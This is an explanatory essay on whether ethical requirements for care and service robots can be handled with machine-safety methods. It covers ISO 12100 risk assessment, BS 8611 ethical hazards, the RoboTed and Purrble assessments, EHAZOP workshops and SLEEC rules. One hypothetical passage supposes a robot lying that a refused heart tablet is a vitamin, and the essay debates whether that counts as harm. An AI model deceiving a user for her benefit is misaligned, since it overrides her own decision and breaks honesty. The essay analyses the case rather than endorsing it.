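# How far ethical requirements for service robots can be formalised as safety engineering

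## What is a service robot, and how does safety engineering treat a requirement?

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial manufacturing, in homes, hospitals, care homes or shops. Some vacuum floors, while others disinfect rooms, deliver goods or help disabled people eat. These robots work close to people who have no training with them, some of whom are ill, old or confused. They should therefore respect a refusal, protect privacy and avoid deceiving the people they serve, as well as avoid injuring anyone. A demand based on a value such as autonomy, privacy, dignity or care is an ethical requirement. Engineers have tried to handle ethical requirements with a method from machine safety, where it is used for physical hazards such as hot surfaces and moving arms. They look for what could go wrong, write down precisely what the robot must do about it, and check that the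 robot does it.

ISO 8373, the International Organization for Standardization's shared vocabulary for robot makers, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them (ISO, 2021). Autonomy here means only the ability to do intended tasks from sensor readings without human intervention, and is unrelated to the autonomy of a patient who declines treatment. A service robot is any robot in personal or professional use that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment. Examples include carrying items, giving physical support, grooming, cooking and cleaning. The standard doesn't define "personal" or "professional". *World Robotics* (2025), the yearly market report of the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, distinguishes consumer from professional robots by who operates them. A consumer robot has to be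 safe for a layperson to use, while a professional one needs a trained operator.

For ethical requirements, the distinction between a defined task and an open-ended role matters more. In a defined task, the designer lists the actions, the users, the setting and the end point before anyone uses the robot. Reminding one patient about one medicine is a defined task. At eight in the morning the robot drives to the patient, announces that the tablet is due, waits for an answer, repeats itself once, records the result and leaves. A designer can write everything the robot may do on one page, along with most of what the patient is likely to reply. In an open-ended household role, the robot is a general helper, and residents can ask for things that no designer listed. They may want the same reminder, but they may also say "tell my daughter I'm asleep", or "throw those letters away" when the letters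 belong to somebody else. The hardware may be identical in both cases, but the designer settles less beforehand in the open-ended role.

### The risk-assessment cycle

The general method for machines stands in ISO 12100, which ISO (2010) published as the base for its more specific safety standards. The 2010 edition still applies while a revision is under way; ISO (2026) had a new draft out for comment until 14 September 2026. Three definitions carry most of the weight. Harm is "physical injury or damage to health", a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the combination of how probable the harm is and how severe. Harm in this sense is narrow. It leaves out damage to property and pets, and an insult or a breach of privacy counts only if somebody's health suffers. (The British standard BS 8611 widens the idea of a hazard to take in ethical harm.)

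The designer then works through five actions in a fixed order.

1. State the limits of the machine. These include the intended use, meaning use according to the instructions, and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the designer did not intend but that "readily predictable human behaviour" can produce. They also include the people: their age, strength, eyesight and training, and the visitors and children who may wander past.
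2. List the hazards, for normal working, for malfunctions and for unplanned human behaviour. Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO 12100* (2012), the Malaysian adoption of the standard, gives carelessness, reflexes and taking the "line of least resistance" as examples of such behaviour.
3. Estimate the risk of each hazard. Severity runs from slight through serious to death. Probability depends on how often and how long people are exposed, how likely the triggering event is, and whether a person could get out of the way. Good numbers are often missing, and in many applications a qualitative estimate is all that anyone can give.
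4. Evaluate the risk, which means deciding whether it needs reducing.
5. Reduce it, first by design, then by guards and protective devices, and last by warnings and instructions.

The fifth action puts design changes first because only they can remove a hazard altogether, and a property built into the machine tends to stay there, whereas guards fail or people defeat them, and people ignore instructions. The text that Standards Malaysia adopted therefore forbids using warnings as a substitute for the first two kinds of measure. After each reduction, the designer estimates the risk again, checks whether the new measure has created a new hazard, and repeats the loop until the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is low enough.

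Under the 2010 text, risk must be reduced at least as far as the law requires, taking into account the current state of the art. In a draft of the revision, ISO (2025) defines tolerable risk as a level that people accept in a given context, based on the "current values of society". Ordinary machine safety therefore already involves a value judgement, which goes unnoticed mostly because people agree fairly well about injuries such as burns and crushed fingers.

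ISO 13482 gives more detailed requirements for robots in homes and care. The published edition (ISO, 2014) covers personal care robots, including the "mobile servant robot", a class that would include a drink-carrying robot. A revision now in final draft extends the scope to personal and professional service robots generally. For most hazards, the draft that ISO circulated in 2024 uses the same sequence of design, safeguards and information, followed by a clause on verification and validation. The hazards it covers include extreme temperatures and instability while carrying loads, as well as mental stress and autonomous decisions.

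ISO 8373 defines a medical robot as one intended for use as medical electrical equipment, and does not count it as a service robot. Medical robots follow the risk management for medical devices, whose general standard is ISO 14971, while service robots follow the machinery standards. Because the classification depends on intended use, two robots that look alike can be classified differently, and a robot that reminds people about medicine is a borderline case. Guidance from ISO (2019) on applying ISO 13482 refers designers to medical-device standards, such as the IEC 60601 series on medical electrical equipment, where the two fields overlap.

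### From a hot drink to a testable requirement

A wheeled robot with a tray might, for example, bring tea from the kitchen to an older woman in her armchair. Its intended use is to carry one cup on one floor of the house for one resident. Foreseeable misuse includes the woman reaching for the cup while the robot is still moving, a grandchild pulling at the tray, and a visitor putting an open saucepan on it.

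The next step is to identify the hazards. *Failing Gracefully* (2026), a paper on household robots that plan for their own failures, uses the example of a robot carrying a bowl of hot soup to distinguish three things that can do damage, namely the robot's body, the object it carries and the contents of that object. In the tea example, the robot's base can trip her, the cup can hit her and the tea can scald her. We follow the scalding hazard here.

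The severity of a scald depends heavily on the liquid's temperature. Tea and coffee frequently reach the customer at about 71 to 85 °C, according to *Impact of Very Hot Drink Consumption Habits, Age, and Sex*. *Preventable Burns from Domestic Tap Water* reports that water at 60 °C causes deep burns in an adult after three seconds and full-thickness burns after five. *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital* gives 20 to 30 seconds for a deep second-degree burn at 55 °C and nine minutes for a second-degree burn at 49 °C.

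Those figures are for skin in contact with water at a given temperature, but a spill cools. Log (2017), in *Modeling Skin Injury from Hot Spills on Clothing*, calculated what happens when a hot drink lands on a clothed lap and the wet fabric holds it against the skin. Liquid temperature had the largest effect in the model. For the smallest spill, which only just wets the cloth, the threshold for a superficial partial-thickness burn was about 80 to 85 °C. Larger spills caused more severe burns at lower temperatures. A limit based on the smallest spill would therefore be about 30 °C higher than one based on the tap-water figures. The machinery standard favours the lower limit because it calls for designers to consider the highest foreseeable severity as well as the most likely one, and a whole cup spilled in the lap is foreseeable.

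The risk of harm also depends on the person. *Scald Burns While Bathing Among Elderly People in Japan* lists reduced activity and disturbed sensation, for instance after a stroke or with diabetes, among the factors that make burns likely at temperatures others find comfortable. The woman in the armchair may feel the heat late and move away slowly, so spilled tea is more likely to harm her. If the robot makes four trips a day and spills one cup in a thousand, it will make 1,460 trips a year and spill between one and two cups, which few people would call acceptable for near-boiling tea.

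The designer then reduces the risk, starting with the design itself. The tea can be cooler, the cup can have a lid and a broad base, and the robot can move slowly and set the cup on a side table instead of handing it over. Next, the designer adds protective devices, such as a temperature sensor that keeps the robot in the kitchen while the tea is too hot and a tilt sensor that stops the robot if the cup tips. A spoken warning comes last and is the least effective, since the person being served may be dozing or hard of hearing.

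"The robot shall not scald the user" is a good aim, but it is a poor requirement because nobody can test it without waiting for an accident or guessing at one. A testable version is "When carrying a drink, the robot shall not leave the kitchen unless the liquid is at or below 50 °C and the lid is closed." The 50 °C limit is a choice, but the hospital in the tap-water study used the same cut-off for its outlets. A tester can fill cups at 45, 49, 51 and 80 °C, leave some lids open, measure the true temperature with a reference thermometer and check which cups the robot carries out of the kitchen. If the robot's sensor can be wrong by two degrees, its software must keep the robot in the kitchen whenever the sensor reads above 48 °C.

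### Verification and validation

A specification is a precise statement of what the robot must and must not do, made up of sentences like that one. Verification checks that the robot, or a model of it, meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification requires the right thing. ISO 8373 draws nearly the same distinction. It defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that a product fulfils the requirements, and validation as confirming that it fulfils the requirements for "a specific intended use".

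Suppose the tea robot completes 500 trials and never leaves the kitchen with an open lid or a drink above 50 °C. It passes verification. In the house, the woman takes a sip and puts the cup aside, because the tea is at least twenty degrees cooler than a café would serve it. After a week she walks unsteadily to the kitchen and boils the kettle herself. The robot still meets every requirement in its specification, but it has failed validation because she is in more danger than before it arrived. Another thousand temperature trials would not have revealed this, since they would all have tested the same requirement.

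ISO 12100 requires the designer to consider whether people have a reason to get round a protective measure, such as the measure interfering with something the user prefers. The designer of the tea robot could raise the temperature limit to 60 °C and rely more on the lid, or let the woman choose. But then somebody has to decide how much risk an adult may take with her own tea, which nobody can work out from burn data. Verification can establish whether a specification determines what the robot does, but not whether what it does is right.

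An open-ended role first causes trouble at validation, which needs an intended use to check against. "Whatever the residents ask" hardly narrows that use down. Foreseeable misuse becomes just as vague, and the risk assessment in the 2025 draft of ISO 12100 excludes behaviour that is not readily predictable. One response is to analyse hazards when a request is made instead of during design. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a language model examines each command before the robot acts on it. The model checks the task, the environment and the user for four categories of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential), which the paper adapts from ISO 13482 and ISO 12100. This makes twelve combinations to assess per command. The steps resemble a designer's, but they leave no time for people to argue about the list of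 hazards before the robot acts.

### What an ethical requirement needs in order to fit

The cycle was developed around bodily injury, which is still the main focus of research. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most of the work was on physical safety, with less on standards or on social and ethical questions. But the steps aren't specific to physical harm, so an ethical requirement can go through them if it has the four features that made the scald possible to handle this way. Having these features doesn't guarantee that a requirement is right. For example, the 50 °C limit had all four, but the woman still boiled her own kettle.

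1. Someone can name the harm. "Scald" picks out an injury, a victim and a cause. "Loss of dignity" has to become about as definite, for example "a visitor sees her undressed", before anyone can estimate how likely it is or how bad.
2. The robot can detect the relevant facts. A sensor reads the temperature of tea. A microphone picks up a spoken "no", but a "yes" from someone who is merely tired of being asked sounds much like any other.
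3. People can agree on an acceptable response in advance. Few would object to a robot that waits in the kitchen until the tea has cooled. If a patient skips a heart tablet and forbids the robot to tell anyone, her doctor and her daughter may want different things from it, and she may want a third.
4. Someone can test compliance. A tester has to be able to set up the situation, run the robot and tell from the record whether it passed. "Be considerate" gives the tester nothing to look for until somebody writes down what a considerate robot does.

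## Can an ethical concern be handled as a hazard?

Under the machinery standard's definition, a robot that lies to its user does no harm unless the lie makes her ill. British Standard BS 8611 widens that definition but keeps most of the machinery standard's method. BSI, the British national standards body, published the first edition on 30 April 2016 and withdrew it on 27 March 2023, according to BSI's *BS 8611:2016 Robots and robotic devices* (2016). A revised edition was published in 2023.

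Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, quote the three central definitions from the 2016 edition. An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". An ethical hazard is a potential source of ethical harm. An ethical risk is the probability of that harm, given the frequency and severity of people's exposure to the hazard. Severity here describes the exposure, whereas in ISO 12100 it describes the injury. It isn't obvious what would count as severe exposure to deception, which could be one large lie or small ones throughout the day.

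The 2016 edition sorts twenty hazards into four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include deception, loss of trust, breaches of privacy, addiction, loss of employment and anthropomorphisation (people's habit of crediting a machine with human qualities). *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) also names inappropriate trust in the robot, and BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation* mentions over-dependence.

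BS 8611 also treats a robot's trust in the wrong person as a hazard. A trade-press guide, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), reproduces the standard's row for it, which lists malign or inadequate human control as the risk and a model of appropriate human control as the mitigation. A comment advises designers to make the robot reach a safe state in whatever else it is doing. The row also lists software verification and expert guidance as ways to check the result.

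Designers reduce an ethical risk in the same order as a physical one, starting with the design, and aim for a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The 2016 text adds that a robot's ethical risk should not exceed that of a human operator doing the same thing. BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) describes the revision as mainly updating the table of hazards and two clauses, which in the first edition covered ethical guidelines and verification and validation.

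BS 8611 is advisory, and nobody can claim compliance with it. Menon and Rainer point out that the law requires people to show that they have dealt with a system's safety hazards, but not its ethical hazards. BSI's notice of the planned revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, also warns that the proposed mitigations may not be enough in every scenario.

The 2016 edition suggests checking a mitigation by user validation, software verification, expert guidance, economic and social assessment, legal assessment and compliance tests. These methods can give different results for the same robot. Suppose the designers of a companion robot forbid it to claim feelings. Software verification can search a large sample of the robot's sentences for "I like you" and similar phrases. In user validation, somebody asks the people who live with the robot whether they think it is fond of them, and some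 may say yes although it has never claimed to be. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* reports two warnings from the clause on checking. The assessment needs a precise ethical specification, which may be hard to obtain, and validation results may differ between users.

### A worked example: RoboTed

Winfield and Winkle invented a toy, RoboTed, to show how an assessment works. RoboTed is a teddy bear that learns a child's face and name, responds to hugs and tickles, sings, and tells stories that the child can interrupt with questions. It also serves as a child minder, letting parents watch, listen and speak through it remotely. It has cameras for eyes, motorised limbs for crawling, and an internet connection to a chatbot. A care robot may share most of the features that cause concern, including the camera, the voice and a user who may grow attached to it.

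The assessment has thirteen rows, covering physical, psychological, privacy and security, and environmental risks. Seven of them run roughly as follows.

| Hazard | Risk | Level | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripping | Someone falls over the crawling bear | Medium | The bear makes a crawling sound as it moves |
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a "RoboTed needs to sleep now" function |
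| Deception | The child believes that the bear has feelings for her | Medium | The chatbot avoids language that suggests feelings |
| Over-trust by the child | She can't tell whether her parents are listening | High | The bear signals when child-minder mode starts and uses the parents' own voices in it |
| Over-trust by the parents | They come to rely on the bear to mind the child | High | Remove the child-minder function |
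| Privacy | Someone steals images and voice recordings of the child | Medium | Immediate deletion of personal data, in a way that an auditor can check |
| Lack of transparency | Investigators can't reconstruct an accident | High | A secure data logger inside the bear |

The largest design change is the removal of the child minder function. Winfield and Winkle judged the risk and its consequences too great for a warning or indicator to be enough, so they removed the function as a machine designer might remove a blade. This also makes the mitigation for the child's own over-trust unnecessary. Their other changes add the sleep function, restrict what the chatbot may say and put a logger in the bear.

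Some of the mitigations conflict with each other. To prevent addiction, RoboTed says it "needs to sleep now", but a child who hears this will probably conclude that the toy gets tired, which is the belief that the chatbot's restricted language is supposed to prevent. A second pass through the table ought to reveal this conflict. Saying "playtime is over" would limit play without the pretence. The logger similarly conflicts with the deletion of personal data, but Winfield and Winkle reduce the privacy risk by keeping the log inside the bear and storing only the last few hours.

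They call the process subjective and say it works only if the team thinks critically and creatively about what could go wrong. Several of the hazards they identified were missing from the standard, including weak security, lack of transparency and the uncanny valley (the unease people feel at something almost lifelike).

Two years later, in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise on a toy that was already on sale. Purrble is a plush animal meant to help children calm themselves. Its heartbeat races until the child strokes it, then slows to a purr. It has no camera or network connection, so the team found no privacy risks. But a child might come to depend on Purrble and grow more anxious when the battery dies. Other people might take the toy as a sign of mental illness and bully the child. Winfield and colleagues doubt that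 an assessor would easily find such indirect effects with BS 8611 alone. The team found them because it included people with experience in psychology, ethics and social robotics as well as engineering.

### A hospital robot and workshops with guide words

McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, assessed a robot while it was being introduced to the radiology department of a European hospital. They began with an ethics canvas, a worksheet on which a team sets out whom a technology affects and how. They identified 49 ways the robot was likely to affect the main groups of people involved and 11 ways failure or misuse could disrupt the service, and from these they derived eight mitigation measures. They then carried out a BS 8611 assessment, in which they identified nine risks with a high likelihood and derived eight further measures.

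McGinn and colleagues found the two tools complementary, describing the canvas as subjective and bottom-up and the risk assessment as broader, more top-down and more objective. Half of the sixteen measures came only from the risk assessment. A team that stopped after the canvas would have missed them despite having listed sixty effects, so even a long list of concerns can be incomplete. To learn whether the measures helped patients or staff, a hospital would have to compare what happened with and without them.

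Safety engineers have an older technique for making a list more complete. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team applies a fixed set of guide words to each part of a system. In a chemical plant, applying "more" to the flow in a pipe raises the question "what if more liquid flows than we intended?" *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts this technique to ethics. It replaces the designer's intention with the user's expectation, because a user who believes that a robot is biased may suffer from that belief even if it is false. Its seven guide words are "more", "less", "early", "late", "opposite", "in addition" and "never". Participants apply them to what the robot does, how it looks and how far it acts by itself.

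The trial took place in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House with ARI, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen. Participants considered three functions: reminding the user to take medication at a set time, offering a video call with a relative when the user's activity and facial expression suggest loneliness, and proposing stretching exercises after a long period without movement.

When the group applied "more" to the video calls, they first considered a user who finds any monitoring of her face intrusive, and then one who has forgotten that the monitoring goes on. They imagined the user losing the ability or will to arrange calls herself, and losing concentration because ARI keeps interrupting. After a longer discussion, they reached less obvious possibilities. She might come to prefer ARI to people, start to see her facial expressions as a problem, or believe that she is lonely because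 the robot keeps suggesting it. The group called this last hazard erosion of confidence and found no entry for it in BS 8611.

The guide word "opposite" drew attention to cultures that value periods of seclusion, when an offer of company is unwelcome. It also led to a second hazard missing from the standard, called lack of associative control. If ARI always offers company as a remedy, the user may begin to associate company with something being wrong.

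Menon and colleagues counted 21 hazards, but this total includes privacy, consent, autonomy and control twice, once for the video calls and once for the exercises. The group ran out of time before working through the medicine reminder. All five participants were the paper's authors, who acknowledge that this may have biased the results, so their unanimous approval of the method is weak evidence for it.

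In 2025, Menon, Rainer and colleagues extended the method in *X-HAZOP*. They added "different" as an eighth guide word and introduced a preparatory method called CHAZOP, in which people apply guide words to the plot, characters and setting of a text to produce descriptions of a robot that laypeople can follow. They also held a second EHAZOP workshop with thirteen pupils aged 13 to 17 at a girls' school in Hatfield, this time with Pepper, a smaller humanoid. The pupils noticed more quickly than the researchers had that the robot's prompts did not account for cultural differences. Cultural flattening became the third hazard on the list of those missing from BS 8611. It occurs when a user comes to feel that she ought to live as the robot suggests and loses touch with her own customs.

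Of the pupils who answered the question, 75% (at most nine in a class of thirteen) thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP.

A single small workshop is enough to show that teenagers can use the guide words, or that the standard's list has gaps. But no comparison group discussed the same robot without the guide words, so nobody knows how much they contributed. Two workshops also can't show how many hazards both groups missed, or whether two similar groups would produce similar lists. The participants were researchers and schoolchildren, whereas many users of assistive robots are frail or ill. Menon and colleagues had tried CHAZOP only on fiction by amateur and professional writers, and left running the whole process, from description to hazards, for later work.

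### Can anyone score a loss of dignity?

After listing the hazards, a team has to estimate their risks, and here the analogy with burns becomes weaker. Doctors know how to grade a burn, but Winfield and colleagues report that no agreed measures exist for over-trust or for a child's excessive dependence on a toy. They rated the risk that Purrble disrupts family relationships as low, medium and high at once, because families differ so much. That rating doesn't help a manufacturer decide what to fix first. In the RoboTed assessment, the letters stand for likelihood, and severity has no column. Winfield and Winkle discuss severity only in the text, where they explain why the child minder has to be removed.

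Loss of dignity is even harder to handle as a hazard, because its severity depends on the person. Suppose a care robot announces in front of a visitor that it is time to change a resident's incontinence pad. One resident might laugh, while another might stop inviting people. A severity rating of "medium" would fit neither reaction. The designer could sensibly ask each resident beforehand, but would then be relying on those conversations instead of a severity scale.

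Likelihood raises a different difficulty, because data on ethical harms are missing. At least some physical accidents are recorded. Sárosi describes an analysis of 303 reports of accidents between people and robots, which found seven recurring patterns, such as unexpected activation and errors in sensor communication. But a woman who slowly learns to distrust her own feelings doesn't file an accident report, and she may never notice the change.

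Research on humanoid robots does little to fill the gap. In Sárosi's review of 121 studies, social and ethical questions receive less attention than physical safety but more than cybersecurity and standards. Much of this work is about trust, acceptance and privacy worries, and some studies examine what makes people trust a robot more. This doesn't give hazard analysts what they need, because high trust may itself be the problem. A user who believes everything a deceptive robot tells her will also report that she accepts it. Sárosi adds that risk assessment methods rarely capture factors such as trust and perceived safety. The review covers only English-language, peer-reviewed work on humanoids from 2021 to 2025, so better data may exist on other care robots.

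Defenders of ethical risk assessment can reply that physical risk matrices also rest on judgements, such as how often the tea robot is assumed to spill and how much risk people will tolerate. Safety practice can also be looser than the standards suggest. Sárosi cites a review of research on human–robot collaboration in which more than half of the studies referred to no safety standard and a quarter reported no explicit safety measures.

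This is a good reply to anyone who thinks ethical risks are too subjective to assess at all. A panel can agree that the child minder matters more than the battery without putting a number on either, and that is enough to change a design. But assessors who disagree about the announcement of the pad may not even agree that anything bad has happened, whereas they would still agree on what 60 °C does to skin if they disagreed about how hot the tea may be. Winfield and colleagues therefore advise design teams not to rely on their own judgement but to involve users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, with psychologists or social scientists to help ask the questions and interpret the answers.

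Some wrongs leave the victim better off, and neither better data nor a wider panel would help with these. Suppose a woman of sound mind refuses her heart tablet, and a robot tells her the tablet is a vitamin. She takes it every morning, feels well and lives longer. Under the definition in BS 8611, the lie is an ethical harm only if her psychological, societal or environmental well-being is likely to suffer, and so far her well-being has improved. Many people would still say the robot wronged her, because it tricked her out of a decision that was hers to make.

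Deception is on the standard's list, so an assessor has a row for this case, but it is hard to decide which harm to enter there. An obvious candidate is the loss of trust if she finds out, but a more convincing lie would then reduce the risk while deceiving her just as much. The human benchmark doesn't exclude the lie either, because relatives and carers sometimes tell lies of this kind, and a robot that lied no more than they do would pass.

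An assessor could count the deception itself as a harm, even if the user never discovers it. But the lie would then be weighed against its benefits, and several extra years of life may well outweigh it. Somebody who thinks the lie is wrong whatever it achieves wants a prohibition instead, such as "the robot shall not tell a user that a medicine is something else". A prohibition needs no severity score, and a tester can verify compliance by checking what the robot tells its users.

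## Can an ethical principle be written as a rule that a machine can check?

A ban on lying about medicines is easy to write down because it has no exceptions, but most of what people want from a care robot does have them. For example, a robot in a nursing home should open the curtains when a resident asks, unless she is undressed, and perhaps even then if she is highly distressed. Townsend and colleagues worked through this case in 2022 when they proposed SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, as Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) recount in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. Each rule states a requirement as a trigger, a response, usually a time limit, and exceptions. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), the rules specify how the robot responds to particular conditions it meets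 while pursuing its goals, not what those goals are.

### From a principle to a rule

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the method on ALMI, a prototype home-care robot with an arm and a mobile base. Its user has mild cognitive and physical impairments. The project team worked with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose two jobs for the robot. In the first, ALMI helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by fetching ingredients and reminding her of the steps. In the second, it calls emergency support if she is lying on the floor or if there is a fire.

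The designers begin by listing what the robot can sense and do, because these capabilities determine which principles matter. A camera that can spot a fall can also film the user undressing, so it raises a privacy concern. A robot that can tell when somebody is unwell needs a way to fetch help to meet the duty of care. A group then picks the principles that apply, such as autonomy or non-maleficence (avoiding harm). It should include developers, ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, regulators and users.

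No sensor can measure autonomy, so the group has to find a proxy for it, something the robot can detect or do. For emergency calls after a fall, the proxy is assent. The group maps assent to speech recognition, a capability that supplies a yes-or-no value named humanAssents. That value is needed to write the rule that the robot calls for help after a fall unless the user does not assent. Each step loses some meaning, because autonomy covers much more than answering a question, and a spoken answer can convey more than a yes or a no.

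If a rule depends on a fact that the robot can't detect, the designers have to go back and either add a capability or drop the function that made the rule necessary. Calinescu and colleagues say that a team that never reaches a stable combination of capabilities and rules should stop the project, and they consider stopping a good outcome.

### How to read a rule

The SLEEC language distinguishes events from measures. An event, such as MealTime or CallEmergencySupport, happens at an instant, and its name starts with a capital letter. A measure, such as userOccupied, is a fact the robot can look up at any time. Its value may be yes or no, a number or a point on a scale. Some measures come straight from a sensor, while software infers others. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*,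 give the example of a user's distress, which software might infer from her heart rate, face and tone of voice.

The basic rule has the form "when this event happens and this condition holds, then do that within so many minutes". The condition is optional. The time limit is also optional, except in a ban, because without one a single trigger would disable the action permanently. The writer can add "otherwise" to say what happens if the robot misses a deadline. "Unless" introduces a defeater, an exception that cancels or replaces the normal response. The first of ALMI's rules reads "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". The table below lists all three of ALMI's rules.

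| Rule | Trigger | Required response | Time limit | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser | 10 minutes | If userOccupied, RemindLater instead |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport | 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport | 4 minutes | If not humanAssents, no call for 4 minutes |

An exception introduced by "unless" can remove a duty without forbidding the action. Troquard and colleagues discuss the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". It means that she attends if she isn't in Rome, but if she is, she might still join remotely. In the same way, a rule that said only "call for help after a fall unless the user does not assent" would remove the duty to call but leave the robot free to call anyway. R3 goes further and forbids the call for four minutes, a difference that a user who said no would notice.

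Chains of exceptions cause more trouble because they can be read in two ways. Suppose a medicine robot has the rule "when MedicineDue then RemindUser unless userAsleep then RemindLater unless doseCritical then CallNurse", and the user is awake when a critical dose falls due. Getir Yaman and colleagues give the language a semantics in which the last exception overrides the others whenever it holds, so the robot calls the nurse even though the user could take the tablet herself. Troquard and colleagues make each exception depend on the one before it, so the robot calls the nurse only if the user is asleep and the dose is critical. In this case it would remind the user, which is probably what the writer of the rule meant.

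Troquard and colleagues acknowledge that one could group the exceptions differently. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) also argues that earlier formalisations, which treat "unless" as an inclusive "or", lead to logical inconsistencies. In the SLEEC language, the writer can use curly brackets to show which response an exception belongs to, and should do so when writing two exceptions in a row.

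### A fall followed by a fire

Each of ALMI's rules looks sensible on its own, but R2 and R3 together can leave the robot with no permitted action. If the user falls and tells the robot not to call anyone, and the smoke alarm then goes off, R2 requires a call because of the smoke, but R3 forbids it because she refused.

Whether the robot is stuck depends on the timing. Let the ban last T minutes from the fall, let the alarm require a call within D minutes, and let the alarm sound s minutes after the fall. The robot has to call at some point between s and s + D, but it may not call until T has passed. It therefore has no way to comply if the ban covers the whole period in which it has to call:

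s + D ≤ T, or equivalently s ≤ T − D.

With T = 4 and D = 2, the two rules clash if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes. If it sounds at three minutes, the robot can obey both rules by waiting one minute for the ban to end and then calling within the remaining minute.

Calinescu and colleagues resolve the clash by shortening the ban to one minute. T − D is then −1, so the ban always ends before the deadline for the fire call. They give the original ban as four minutes in their table but three in their prose, where they also state that the clash arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the refusal. By the formula, a three-minute ban causes a clash only if the alarm sounds within the first minute. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the clash whichever original figure is correct.

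The repaired rules are consistent, but a robot that obeys them may wait up to a minute before it reports a fire because its user had declined help with a fall, which few people would want. An ordinary defeater can't make smoke an exception to the ban, because the formal semantics fixes the values of the measures when the fall triggers the rule, and the smoke may come later. Calinescu and colleagues describe a solution in the software that applies the rules while the robot works, which gives a smoke alarm priority over the ban. A robot that used this priority to report a fire immediately would break the ban as written.

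*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar conflict, in which one rule blocks a message to a caregiver that another rule requires. The paper treats this as a trade-off between avoiding harm and respecting the user's autonomy and privacy. Software can show the people who wrote the rules that two rules conflict, and during which minutes, but those people still have to decide which value should take priority.

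### The user who cannot answer

R3 has a worse fault, which doesn't involve any other rule. Suppose the user falls and loses consciousness. The robot asks whether it may call for help and gets no reply. Because she has not assented, the defeater, which was meant to protect her autonomy, forbids a call for four minutes. After that, nothing in the rule requires the robot to call.

When the robot asks, the user may say yes, say no or stay silent. The fault lies in the proxy, humanAssents, which has only two values and counts silence as a no. Calinescu and colleagues add a second measure, userResponsive, and apply the ban only if the user is responsive and does not assent.

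| The user's reply | Original R3 | Repaired R3 |
|---|---|---|
| She agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| She refuses | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| She does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

Fixing the rule requires a new capability. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask "Are you okay?" and use deep-learning perception to check for a response. The measure is then only as reliable as the software's assessment of a person lying on the floor, and the rule still doesn't cover a user who refuses and then passes out.

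### How software finds such faults

A careful reader could find both faults in three short rules. But Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a typical robot to have tens of rules, and thirty rules make 435 pairs. People from different professions write the rules, often with different priorities.

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into tock-CSP, a process algebra (a mathematical notation for systems that run side by side). An event called tock marks the passing of one unit of time. To find a conflict, a program called a model checker combines two rules and searches the possible sequences of events for a point where nothing more can happen, or where only time can pass. It then prints the sequence that led there.

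One example is a firefighting drone. If its battery is critical and the air is cool, a rule sends the drone home within a minute. Another rule forbids it from going home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm, since its operators may be there. The model checker found that if the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the battery warning, the drone gets stuck 47 seconds after the alarm, because its minute to go home runs out while it is still forbidden to go. The same method also finds redundant rules. For example, "sound the alarm" is redundant beside "sound the alarm within two seconds", because a drone that follows the second rule always satisfies the first.

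Checking rules in pairs misses conflicts that arise only when three rules apply together. Suppose that after a fall a robot must ring the user's daughter within two minutes or, failing that, sound a siren within two more. A privacy rule forbids ringing the daughter during the first ten minutes after a fall, and a rule protecting the neighbours forbids the siren during the same period. The robot can obey any two of these rules, but not all three.

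Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) check the whole set of rules at once in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into an extended form of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". It then searches for a trace, a timed record of events and measures, that satisfies a given combination of formulas. Let L(R) be the set of all traces that obey every rule in the rule set R. Each kind of fault can then be defined in terms of L(R).

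| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | No trace in L(R) triggers the rule | One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request; another forbids it for 40 minutes |
| Situational conflict | After some permitted history, triggering the rule makes a violation unavoidable | A fall, a refusal and then a smoke alarm |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule leaves L(R) unchanged | One rule opens the curtains within 30 minutes, but two others together already open them within 20 |
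| Over-restrictiveness | No trace in L(R) contains a listed desirable behaviour | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling, so it can't stay with the user for 30 |
| Insufficiency | Some trace in L(R) contains a listed undesirable behaviour | A rule lifts the duty to open the curtains while the user is undressed, but no rule forbids opening them |

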